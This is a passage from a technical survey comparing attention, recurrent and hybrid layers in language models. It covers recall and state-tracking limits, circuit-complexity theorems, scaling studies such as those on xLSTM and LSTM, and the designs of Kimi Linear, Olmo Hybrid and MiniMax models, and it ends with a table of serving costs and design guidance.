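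In hybrid models, recall appears to depend mostly on attention. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that disabling the attention layers of Qwen3.5 hurt question answering more than disabling the recurrent layers did, while the recurrent layers mattered more for predicting ordinary text. Researchers disagree about the extent to which the recurrent state can supply a specific fact. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested models after resetting either the attention cache or the recurrent state, and concludes that the state does not work as a memory for lookup. But *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports that replacing the contents of the recurrent state after the last attention layer made the newly stored answer more likely in all four hybrids tested. Both findings could hold if the state can influence an answer but rarely supply it alone.

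### Three cups and a ball

Tracking makes different demands. Suppose a ball starts under the first of three cups, and someone swaps the cups two at a time:

| Cups swapped | Ball is now under cup |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |

A recurrent network only has to store one of three positions and update it at every swap. The order of the swaps matters, since doing the first two in the opposite order would leave the ball under cup 2 instead of cup 3.

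An attention layer can read all the swaps at once, but the effect of each one depends on where the ball is by then. A model could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on. Combining 1,024 swaps this way takes ten rounds, so a longer game needs a deeper model.

With three cups there is a shortcut. Swapping cups $a$ and $b$ moves the ball from cup $x$ to cup $a+b-x$, if numbers that differ by three count as the same cup. The four swaps in the table therefore give

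$$(1+3)-(1+2)+(2+3)-(1+2)+1=4$$

which is the same as cup 1. A model can add all these terms at once, so a fixed number of layers is enough in principle. With five cups, nobody knows such a shortcut, and there is good reason to believe that none exists.

### Transformers as shallow circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, connected this question to the theory of circuits. Their circuits consist of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of gate layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

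They proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ under these assumptions:

- The number of transformer layers does not grow with the input.
- Each number in the model has at most a constant multiple of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens.
- The feed-forward networks need very little working memory.
- The model answers in one pass, without reading any of its own output.

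The assumption about precision is realistic, since $\log_2 n$ is only about 20 for a million tokens. The result holds because a few layers of threshold gates can carry out each operation in a transformer layer, including the sums over all positions. A fixed number of transformer layers therefore becomes a fixed number of gate layers, so the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train also limits what they can compute.

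Following five objects through arbitrary swaps, as the five-cup game requires, is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no transformer that meets the theorem's assumptions can play the game correctly at every length. A particular transformer could still handle every game of 100 swaps and fail only on longer ones.

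### Why many linear recurrences share the limit

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that Mamba and an earlier design, S4, also stay within TC⁰, even though they carry a state from token to token. This is because their updates are simple. Mamba multiplies each component of the old state by its own factor. Over many tokens these factors form an ordinary product, which is the same in any order and which a shallow circuit can compute. S4 applies the same matrix at every token, so a circuit only needs to compute a power of that matrix. Tracking swaps requires matrices that differ from token to token and whose product depends on their order.

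*The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the result for Mamba to much higher numerical precision. As with transformers, the conclusion that Mamba cannot track five objects depends on the unproved conjecture.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained small models to combine long sequences of permutations. With a fixed number of layers, transformers, S4 and Mamba did not learn the task. A simple nonlinear recurrent network learned it with one layer, as did a linear recurrence whose full transition matrix depended on the current token. A linear update therefore does not by itself prevent a model from learning the task.

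### An update that can swap

The delta rule already multiplies the old state by a matrix that depends on the token, $I-\beta k^{\top}k$. Record the ball under cup 1 as $(1,0,0)$, and let the key for swapping cups 1 and 2 be $k=(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$. The result depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Effect on the first two components | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | averages them | (½, ½, 0) |
| 2 | exchanges them | (0, 1, 0) |

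With $\beta=1$, the state no longer shows which of the two cups holds the ball. With $\beta=2$, the update is an exact swap. Its matrix has an eigenvalue of −1, so it reverses the part of the state that lies along the key. *Yggdrasil* (2026) credits Grazzi and others with a 2025 proof that linear recurrences built from products of such matrices can recognise any regular language, which covers every tracking problem with a fixed number of possible states.

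Standard DeltaNet and its gated version keep $\beta$ between 0 and 1. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) doubled this range for a language model with 7 billion weights. They note that Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear did not. They also trained small models on short programs that repeatedly reassign five variables. The transformer's accuracy fell rapidly as the number of updates grew, while Gated DeltaNet with the wider range stayed almost perfect. With the standard range, Gated DeltaNet scored 22 per cent after 128 updates, barely better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

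The results reversed when the program stored a long list of bits and then read one of them back. The transformer was nearly perfect, but Gated DeltaNet got only 68 per cent right with 128 bits, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Easier and harder kinds of tracking

Most tracking in practice is easier than the five-cup game. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which has four levels of difficulty. A program may set a variable once, overwrite it with a new value, add to its current value, or swap it with another variable. The researchers trained models with 275 million weights on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000 updates.

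Gated DeltaNet stayed accurate at every length on the first three levels. On swaps, it learned the training lengths perfectly, and with the wider range of $\beta$ it stayed accurate up to about ten times those lengths. The transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. They learned the two easiest levels but got worse on longer sequences.

The trained models did not always match the theory. An idealised transformer can solve the first three levels at any length, but the trained ones failed on long sequences. Gated DeltaNet with the standard range of $\beta$ passed the addition tests, although an earlier proof showed that a linear recurrence without negative eigenvalues cannot even tell whether a count is odd. That proof assumed exact arithmetic, and the StateBench paper proves that rounding can make some of this counting possible.

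Current commercial models also struggle with the harder levels. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on setting and overwriting variables, but on addition and swaps they fell to chance once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The circuit theorem is not enough to explain this drop, because it covers only a single pass and these models can also write out their reasoning.

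### Writing down the steps

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can still carry out a long sequential computation by writing out intermediate results, because each pass reads the tokens written so far. For the cup game, it can write "2, 3, 3, 1". Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so it is easy to compute in one pass.

A game of $n$ swaps takes $n$ written positions this way. A model that can combine four swaps in one pass could write a quarter as many, but the number would still grow in proportion to the length of the game. More generally, *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews work showing that a transformer of constant size that writes intermediate steps can simulate any algorithm whose running time grows as a power of the input length. This is again a proof about what a model can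 represent, and training still has to teach the model the right steps. A slow algorithm may also need a very large number of tokens.

Writing the steps is also slow, because generating a token can take hundreds of times as long as processing a prompt token. A recurrent layer that tracks the ball during prefill needs none of these extra tokens. If the model writes one wrong position, the later ones are usually wrong too.

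The method also relies on recall, because the model has to find the next swap in the prompt at every step. This is easy for attention but hard for a fixed-size state. Ye and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard complexity assumptions, writing out steps makes recurrent networks more powerful but still far weaker than transformers that do the same.

### Theorems about mixing attention and recurrence

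Hybrid models can solve some problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues consider a program that swaps five pointers many times and then reads the list entry that one of them points to. The recurrent layers can track the pointers, and an attention layer can fetch the entry. A purely recurrent model runs out of memory once the list is long enough. A pure transformer cannot track the pointers at every length, assuming TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

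Measurements on small trained models agreed with this proof. The hybrid stayed essentially perfect at every size tested, while both pure models got worse. The hybrid again needed the wider range of $\beta$. Without it, accuracy fell to 57 per cent with 128 swaps, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

By contrast, Ye and colleagues prove that recurrent layers cannot always replace full attention. Their task is a chain of lookups. In a simplified version, one table lists each employee's manager, another lists each manager's office, and the model must find the office of a given employee's manager. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, so the model cannot follow the chain as it reads.

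For a chain of $L$ lookups, $L+1$ full-attention layers are enough. A hybrid with only $L-1$ full-attention layers fails, even if $2^{3L^2}$ linear-attention layers follow each one. With two lookups, for example, three full-attention layers can solve the task, but one followed by 4,096 linear layers is not enough. The theorem covers every linear-attention layer that works as a recurrence, including Mamba and DeltaNet, and does not depend on any unproved conjecture. The proof measures how much information can pass between parts of the prompt, and a linear layer can pass on only its fixed-size state.

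However, the theorem applies only when the model is tiny compared with the prompt. For $H$ heads of $d$ components with $p$ bits each, the condition is

$$Hdp\le n^{\,2^{-4L-2}}$$

With two lookups, the exponent is 1/1,024. A layer with 64 heads of 128 components in 16-bit format has $Hdp=131{,}072$, so the prompt would need at least $131{,}072^{1{,}024}$ tokens, a number with more than 5,000 digits. The theorem shows a difference in principle but does not predict how a hybrid will perform on any real prompt. It also does not apply to a model that writes down intermediate results, because even a small one-layer transformer can then follow the chain one lookup at a time.

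## Choosing attention, recurrence or a mix

Besides performance on recall and tracking tests, a developer has to consider the cost of training and of every token the model later reads or writes. In training, attention reaches a given loss with fewer FLOPs than the classic recurrent network, and it also lets chips perform more FLOPs per second because they can work on a whole text at once. Newer recurrent layers have closed much of the gap on both counts, and many developers now combine them with attention.

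### Loss per FLOP and FLOPs per second

If a model needs $C$ FLOPs to reach a target loss and the chips sustain $R$ FLOPs per second, training takes $C/R$ seconds. For an LSTM and a transformer, the ratio of training times is therefore

$$\frac{T_{\text{LSTM}}}{T_{\text{transformer}}}=\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}}\times\frac{R_{\text{transformer}}}{R_{\text{LSTM}}}$$

An LSTM that needs eight times as many FLOPs and runs at half the speed takes 16 times as long to train.

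Most scaling studies plot loss against FLOPs, so they measure only the ratio of the $C$s. They leave out the benefit of parallel training, which was the main reason for dropping recurrence in 2017, and that of FlashAttention, which made training much faster without lowering the FLOP count. Training times reflect both but depend heavily on the software, as the different LSTM programs in the FlashRNN comparison showed.

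### The classic LSTM at equal compute

Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers in 2020, using texts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a text about as well as transformers with the same number of weights. But the LSTMs' predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' kept improving through the whole context.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the difference in compute. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each budget:

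$$L-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute cuts the loss above 1.9 by 19 per cent for the transformer and 14 per cent for the LSTM. By these exponents, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's at equal loss grows about 2.4-fold each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold.

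| Point of comparison | LSTM compute relative to transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3, measured | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 4.4, measured | 29 times |
| Training budgets of 2017, extrapolated | about 77 times |

Both measured losses come from very weak models, since a loss of 4.4 is a perplexity of 81. Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier estimates close to the extrapolated figure, one of 60 times and one of 20 to 50 times. They also trained a transformer without its main post-2017 refinements, and its exponent was 0.089. The steeper curve therefore comes mainly from the original transformer design rather than later improvements.

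The experiments were small, with at most 29 million weights in the transformers and 20.5 million in the LSTMs. Each LSTM had a single layer because a second layer made the results worse. The training sequences were 128 tokens long, and the program cut off the LSTM's gradients after 32 steps, following older practice. The LSTM therefore got no direct training signal for keeping information longer than that, whereas the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings may exist.

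Small errors in the exponents can also greatly change an extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all algorithmic improvements up to 2023, including the move to transformers, made training 3,360 times as efficient. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

### xLSTM at equal compute

Beck and colleagues found the opposite ranking for a newer recurrent design, xLSTM. Despite its name, the version they tested has little in common with the 1997 LSTM. Its layers, called mLSTM, have a matrix-shaped state and a linear update, so training can run in parallel across the sequence. They alternate with feed-forward networks, as attention layers do in a transformer.

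The study covers 672 training runs, 380 of xLSTM models and 292 of transformers. The models had 80 million to 7 billion weights and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For the same number of FLOPs, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformers over almost five orders of magnitude of compute. The advantage also held for models trained on up to 2,200 tokens per weight, far past the compute-optimal point.

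At a given compute budget, the best xLSTM and the best transformer were trained on similar numbers of tokens, but the xLSTM had more weights. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size for these models, both designs fell close to a single line. This suggests that the best xLSTMs were larger because an xLSTM predicts about as well as a transformer of the same size but takes less compute to train.

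The saving depends on the length of the training sequences. By the ratio $n/(12d)$, a transformer with vectors of 1,024 components ($d$) spends about 40 per cent of its compute comparing tokens on sequences of 8,192 tokens ($n$), the usual length in the xLSTM study. The share is 4 per cent with sequences of 128 tokens and vectors of 256 components, as in the largest transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained.

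| | Gundlach and colleagues | Beck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model | one LSTM layer | many mLSTM layers with feed-forward networks |
| State | vectors | matrices |
| Largest recurrent model | 20.5 million weights | 7 billion weights |
| Usual training sequence | 128 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Lower loss at equal FLOPs | transformer | xLSTM |

Both results can therefore be right. A small, single-layer LSTM uses compute less efficiently than a transformer, but this need not be true of every recurrent network. Part of the LSTM's disadvantage may come from lacking other parts of the transformer block, such as residual connections and feed-forward networks, which newer recurrent models include. In ParaRNN, a model combining simplified LSTM layers with feed-forward layers overtook a transformer once the models reached 2.9 billion weights.

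The xLSTM result warrants caution. Three of the paper's five authors work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. The transformers in the comparison use the 2023 Llama 2 design, with full attention in every layer. A transformer with sliding windows in most layers would use much less compute to compare tokens, so if the explanation above is right, the gap would shrink. Beck and colleagues also measured only loss, and a model with low loss can still have poor recall, as the phone-book test showed for Mamba. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) addresses this problem by fitting separate scaling curves for short-context loss and long-context prediction.

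xLSTM was also faster in the study's measurements. With a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, it produced its first token in 30 to 50 per cent less time than a transformer of the same size. The largest xLSTM generated each later token faster than the smallest transformer, but the software probably accounts for part of that result, because such a small transformer should have less data to read per token, even including its cache. Beck and colleagues used a general-purpose library on a single GPU and ran one sequence at a time, conditions very different from those of a busy service.

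### Replacing three layers in four

A model can combine recurrent and attention layers. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang and colleagues used three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer. Only a quarter of the layers keep a cache that grows with the sequence, so the cache is up to 75 per cent smaller than with full attention in every layer.

The team trained this model and two alternatives with the same recipe. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with short prompts, Zhang and colleagues report these scores:

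| Layers | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Full attention with latent vectors | 47.2 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 47.9 |
| Hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention | 51.0 |

The choice of recurrent layer made a larger difference than the switch to a hybrid. The speed gain depends on context length, and on short prompts the hybrid ran at about the same speed as full attention. At 128,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues measured a 3.98-fold speed-up and a score of 84.3 on RULER. At one million tokens, the hybrid generated tokens 6.3 times as fast as full attention. This 6.3-fold speed-up is more than the fourfold reduction in cache would give on its own, probably because a smaller cache also leaves room for larger batches.

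The model in *Kimi Linear* has 48 billion weights. Moonshot later used the same basic design in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Raschka describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of the earlier model, with one new component in its mixture-of-experts layers.

### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3

The most thorough open comparison is *Olmo Hybrid*, from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill and colleagues took the design of Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion weights, and replaced three-quarters of its layers with Gated DeltaNet. They adjusted the number and size of the heads to give both models similar numbers of weights and about the same training speed, so a saving in FLOPs is also a saving in time.

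The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and the same accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU with 49 per cent fewer. After about 6 trillion tokens, it was ahead in mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind in programming (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). It led in all five areas after a further stage of training on selected data, but that comparison was less strictly controlled because the hybrid used a larger batch size and a slightly different selection of data.

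Its scores on RULER, the set of long-context tasks, depend on the length:

| Context length | Olmo 3 with YaRN | Olmo Hybrid with YaRN | Olmo Hybrid without RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

Merrill and colleagues report a gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but only 6 of those points come from changing the layers. The rest appeared when they removed the rotary position encoding late in training. They expected this removal to suit a hybrid because its recurrent layers already carry information about order.

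The hybrid replaces Olmo 3's sliding-window layers with recurrent ones. At 4,000 tokens, a window of 4,096 covers the whole text, so Olmo 3 effectively has full attention in every layer, and it scores higher than the hybrid. The hybrid leads only when texts are longer than the window. The experiment is good evidence that recurrence can beat sliding windows on long texts, but it doesn't show that a hybrid beats a model with full attention in every layer.

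Recurrent layers need less memory than window layers. In Olmo 3's configuration, a window layer with eight key-value heads stores 16.8 megabytes, while a recurrent Gated DeltaNet layer stores 1.1 megabytes. At 32,000 tokens, a full-attention layer with eight key-value heads stores 134 megabytes.

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares the two Olmo models by the kind of token being predicted. The hybrid gives the correct next token a higher probability overall, especially when it is an open-class word such as a noun or verb. The transformer matches the hybrid, and sometimes does better, when the next token repeats something earlier in the text or completes a structure already open. This agrees with the recall tests.

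### Ratios and placement

Hybrid models commonly use three recurrent layers for each attention layer, but the ratio varies. Tan and colleagues list Griffin (2024), with about two recurrent layers for each layer of windowed attention, and Jamba (2024), with about seven Mamba layers for each full-attention layer. A seven-to-one ratio cuts the growing cache to an eighth of the size it would be if every layer used full attention.

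A model can also mix attention and recurrence within a layer. Each layer of Falcon-H1 runs attention heads and recurrent heads in parallel, and the 7-billion-weight version gives recurrence about twice the capacity of attention. Because every layer has attention, every layer can retrieve individual tokens but must also keep a cache.

Developers who already have a trained transformer can convert some of its layers instead of starting again. Lan and colleagues use a procedure with four stages:

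1. They train a recurrent replacement for each attention layer to imitate that layer's output.
2. They choose which layers will keep full attention.
3. They train the resulting hybrid to match the original model's next-token probabilities.
4. They train it further on long texts.

The difficult part is choosing which layers keep attention. If seven layers in a 28-layer model keep it, there are about 1.2 million possible combinations, far too many to train and test. Earlier methods often scored layers one at a time, although the value of one attention layer depends on which others remain. Lan and colleagues instead sample complete combinations and adapt the weights as they go. In models based on Qwen3, this raised the average RULER score by 2.4 points over their previous method, and choosing the layers took less than four GPU-hours for models of up to 8 billion weights.

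### MiniMax's return to full attention

According to *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026), the Chinese company MiniMax first trained a purely recurrent model with about 15 billion weights that performed nearly as well as a transformer. Larger versions had trouble finding exact details in long texts, so the team added one full-attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. After roughly 3,700 pretraining experiments, the company trained MiniMax-01, a hybrid with 456 billion weights and a context of 4 million tokens, and released it in January 2025.

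MiniMax-M1 kept the hybrid design, but M2, released later in 2025, used full attention in all 62 layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains that the earlier hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests such as MMLU and LongBench, but were clearly weaker at larger scale in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts or steps. MiniMax developed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that this was not enough because nobody knew whether the new tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or what other weaknesses remained hidden.

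MiniMax also tried replacing some of M2's attention layers with sliding windows during further training, on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table shows some of the results. The last three rows are for models fine-tuned to follow instructions and use tools.

| Test | Full attention | With window layers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
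| Finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a language learned from the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom support | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail support | 62.3 | 67.5 |

A developer who looked only at MMLU and the 32,000-token test would have seen no loss. But these figures are for windowed attention, not recurrent layers, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives no scores for the recurrent hybrid's weakness in multi-hop reasoning. Sun also suspects that the conversion came too late. The attention heads that retrieve distant tokens had formed early in training, and further training could hardly shift that role to other parts of the model. A model trained as a hybrid from the start may not have this problem.

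MiniMax's different experience could also be due to its recurrent layer, Lightning Attention. It fades old content at a fixed rate, whereas the layers in Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid use token-dependent decay and the delta rule. No published experiment compares these layers at MiniMax's scale, so this explanation is a guess.

### Serving a recurrent state

Sun's other objections concern software. In theory, recurrent layers become cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but three common techniques work less well with a recurrent state:

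- **Low-precision storage.** A program rounds a key or value once, when it stores it. It updates a recurrent state at every token, so rounding errors can build up over a long text.
- **Prefix caching.** A program can cut off a KV cache where two prompts begin to differ, but it can't remove the end of a text from a recurrent state. It can reuse the work only if it saved a copy of the state at or before that point.
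- **Speculative decoding.** When the large model rejects a guessed token, an attention layer simply discards that token's entry. A recurrent layer has already mixed the token into its state, so the program has to go back to a saved copy.

Sun considers all three problems solvable. However, each saved copy of the state would take up 168 megabytes for a recurrent model shaped like Llama 65B, so a service would save copies only at useful points, such as the end of a long set of instructions.

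tscholak (2025), whose team builds hybrid models, argues in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that some readers were wrong to take MiniMax's explanation as a rejection of efficient attention in general. MiniMax's later choices support this reading. MiniMax-M3, released in June 2026, again drops full attention in most layers but does not return to recurrence. It uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers and full attention in the other three. 李 attributes the change to agents, whose growing histories made full attention require too much compute, and cites MiniMax's figure that M3 needs about a twentieth of its predecessor's compute per token at one million tokens.

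### What current models use

Tan and colleagues surveyed 59 documented model releases from 2022 to September 2026. They count a model as a hybrid if it combines different ways of reading earlier text, so a model that mixes window layers and full-attention layers qualifies even without recurrence. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, but 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 were, as were 17 of the 27 from 2026.

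They also compared eleven of the highest-scoring open-weight models available on 22 September 2026:

| Model | Recurrent layers | Layers that read earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | three in four | one in four, full attention |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T and Qwen3.8-27B | three in four | one in four, full attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | three in four | one in four, sparse attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 of 45 | 11 of 45, sparse attention |
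| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | none | 10 full-attention and 60 window layers |
| MiniMax-M3 | none | 3 full-attention and 57 sparse layers |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | none | compressed and sparse attention |
| GLM-5.3 | none | sparse attention |
| K2-Horizon | none | full attention in every layer |

All eleven models can still retrieve individual tokens or small groups of tokens from earlier in the text. Five of them also have recurrent layers, and none relies on recurrence alone. Only K2-Horizon uses full attention throughout.

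The table also shows a newer development, which 李 describes as sparse attention replacing full attention in hybrids. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, most layers are recurrent, and the rest attend only to selected tokens. This addresses the main weakness of earlier hybrids, whose few full-attention layers still needed a lot of compute on very long texts.

The survey describes what developers chose, but it can't show that a particular layer made a model better, because size, training data and later training also affect the scores. Tan and colleagues selected the releases by hand, and they work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The survey also covers only documented designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose very little about the layers in their strongest closed models, so outsiders don't know whether those models use recurrence.

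### Matching the design to the workload

The value of a smaller cache depends on how many users share a chip and how long their texts are. Take a model shaped like Llama 2 70B, with 80 layers, 64 query heads and eight key-value heads. Its 16-bit weights take up about 140 of the 288 gigabytes on a Rubin GPU, which leaves 148 for caches and states. If the recurrent version has 64 heads per layer, each with a state of 128 by 128 numbers, the chip has room for this many users:

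| Tokens per user | Full attention | One attention layer in four | Recurrent layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 882 | 882 | 882 |
| 4,096 | 110 | 320 | 882 |
| 32,768 | 13 | 52 | 882 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 17 | 882 |

If the states need 32-bit numbers to avoid rounding errors, the recurrent designs save memory only above 1,024 tokens, rather than above 512. At 100,000 tokens, the hybrid serves about four times as many users as full attention. Reading the chip's whole memory takes 15 milliseconds, so the total output would be about 270 tokens per second with full attention and 1,100 with the hybrid.

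For a single user, the difference is much smaller. At 4,096 tokens, the full-attention cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes, less than 1 per cent of the data the chip reads for each new token, so replacing most of the attention layers would hardly make replies faster.

Some tasks need a particular kind of layer regardless of the load. Recurrent layers that use the delta rule with the wider range of $\beta$ can help a model follow many changes in order. If the model has to combine details from across a long text, the developer should test this at full length before removing any attention layers, because MiniMax's losses did not show up in shorter tests.

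The table gives a first design to try. Its boundaries are approximate, and a model with a heavily compressed cache can keep attention in every layer for much longer sequences.

| Context length | Need for exact recall | Memory and serving load | First design to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 4,000 tokens | any | ordinary load | full attention with shared key-value heads |
| 4,000 to 100,000 tokens | high | few users, memory to spare | full attention with shared key-value heads |
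| 4,000 to 100,000 tokens | high | many users at once | one full-attention layer for every three recurrent layers |
| More than 100,000 tokens | high | many users or long agent sessions | sparse or compressed attention, with or without recurrent layers |
| Long or endless streams | low | small device or fixed memory limit | recurrent layers only |
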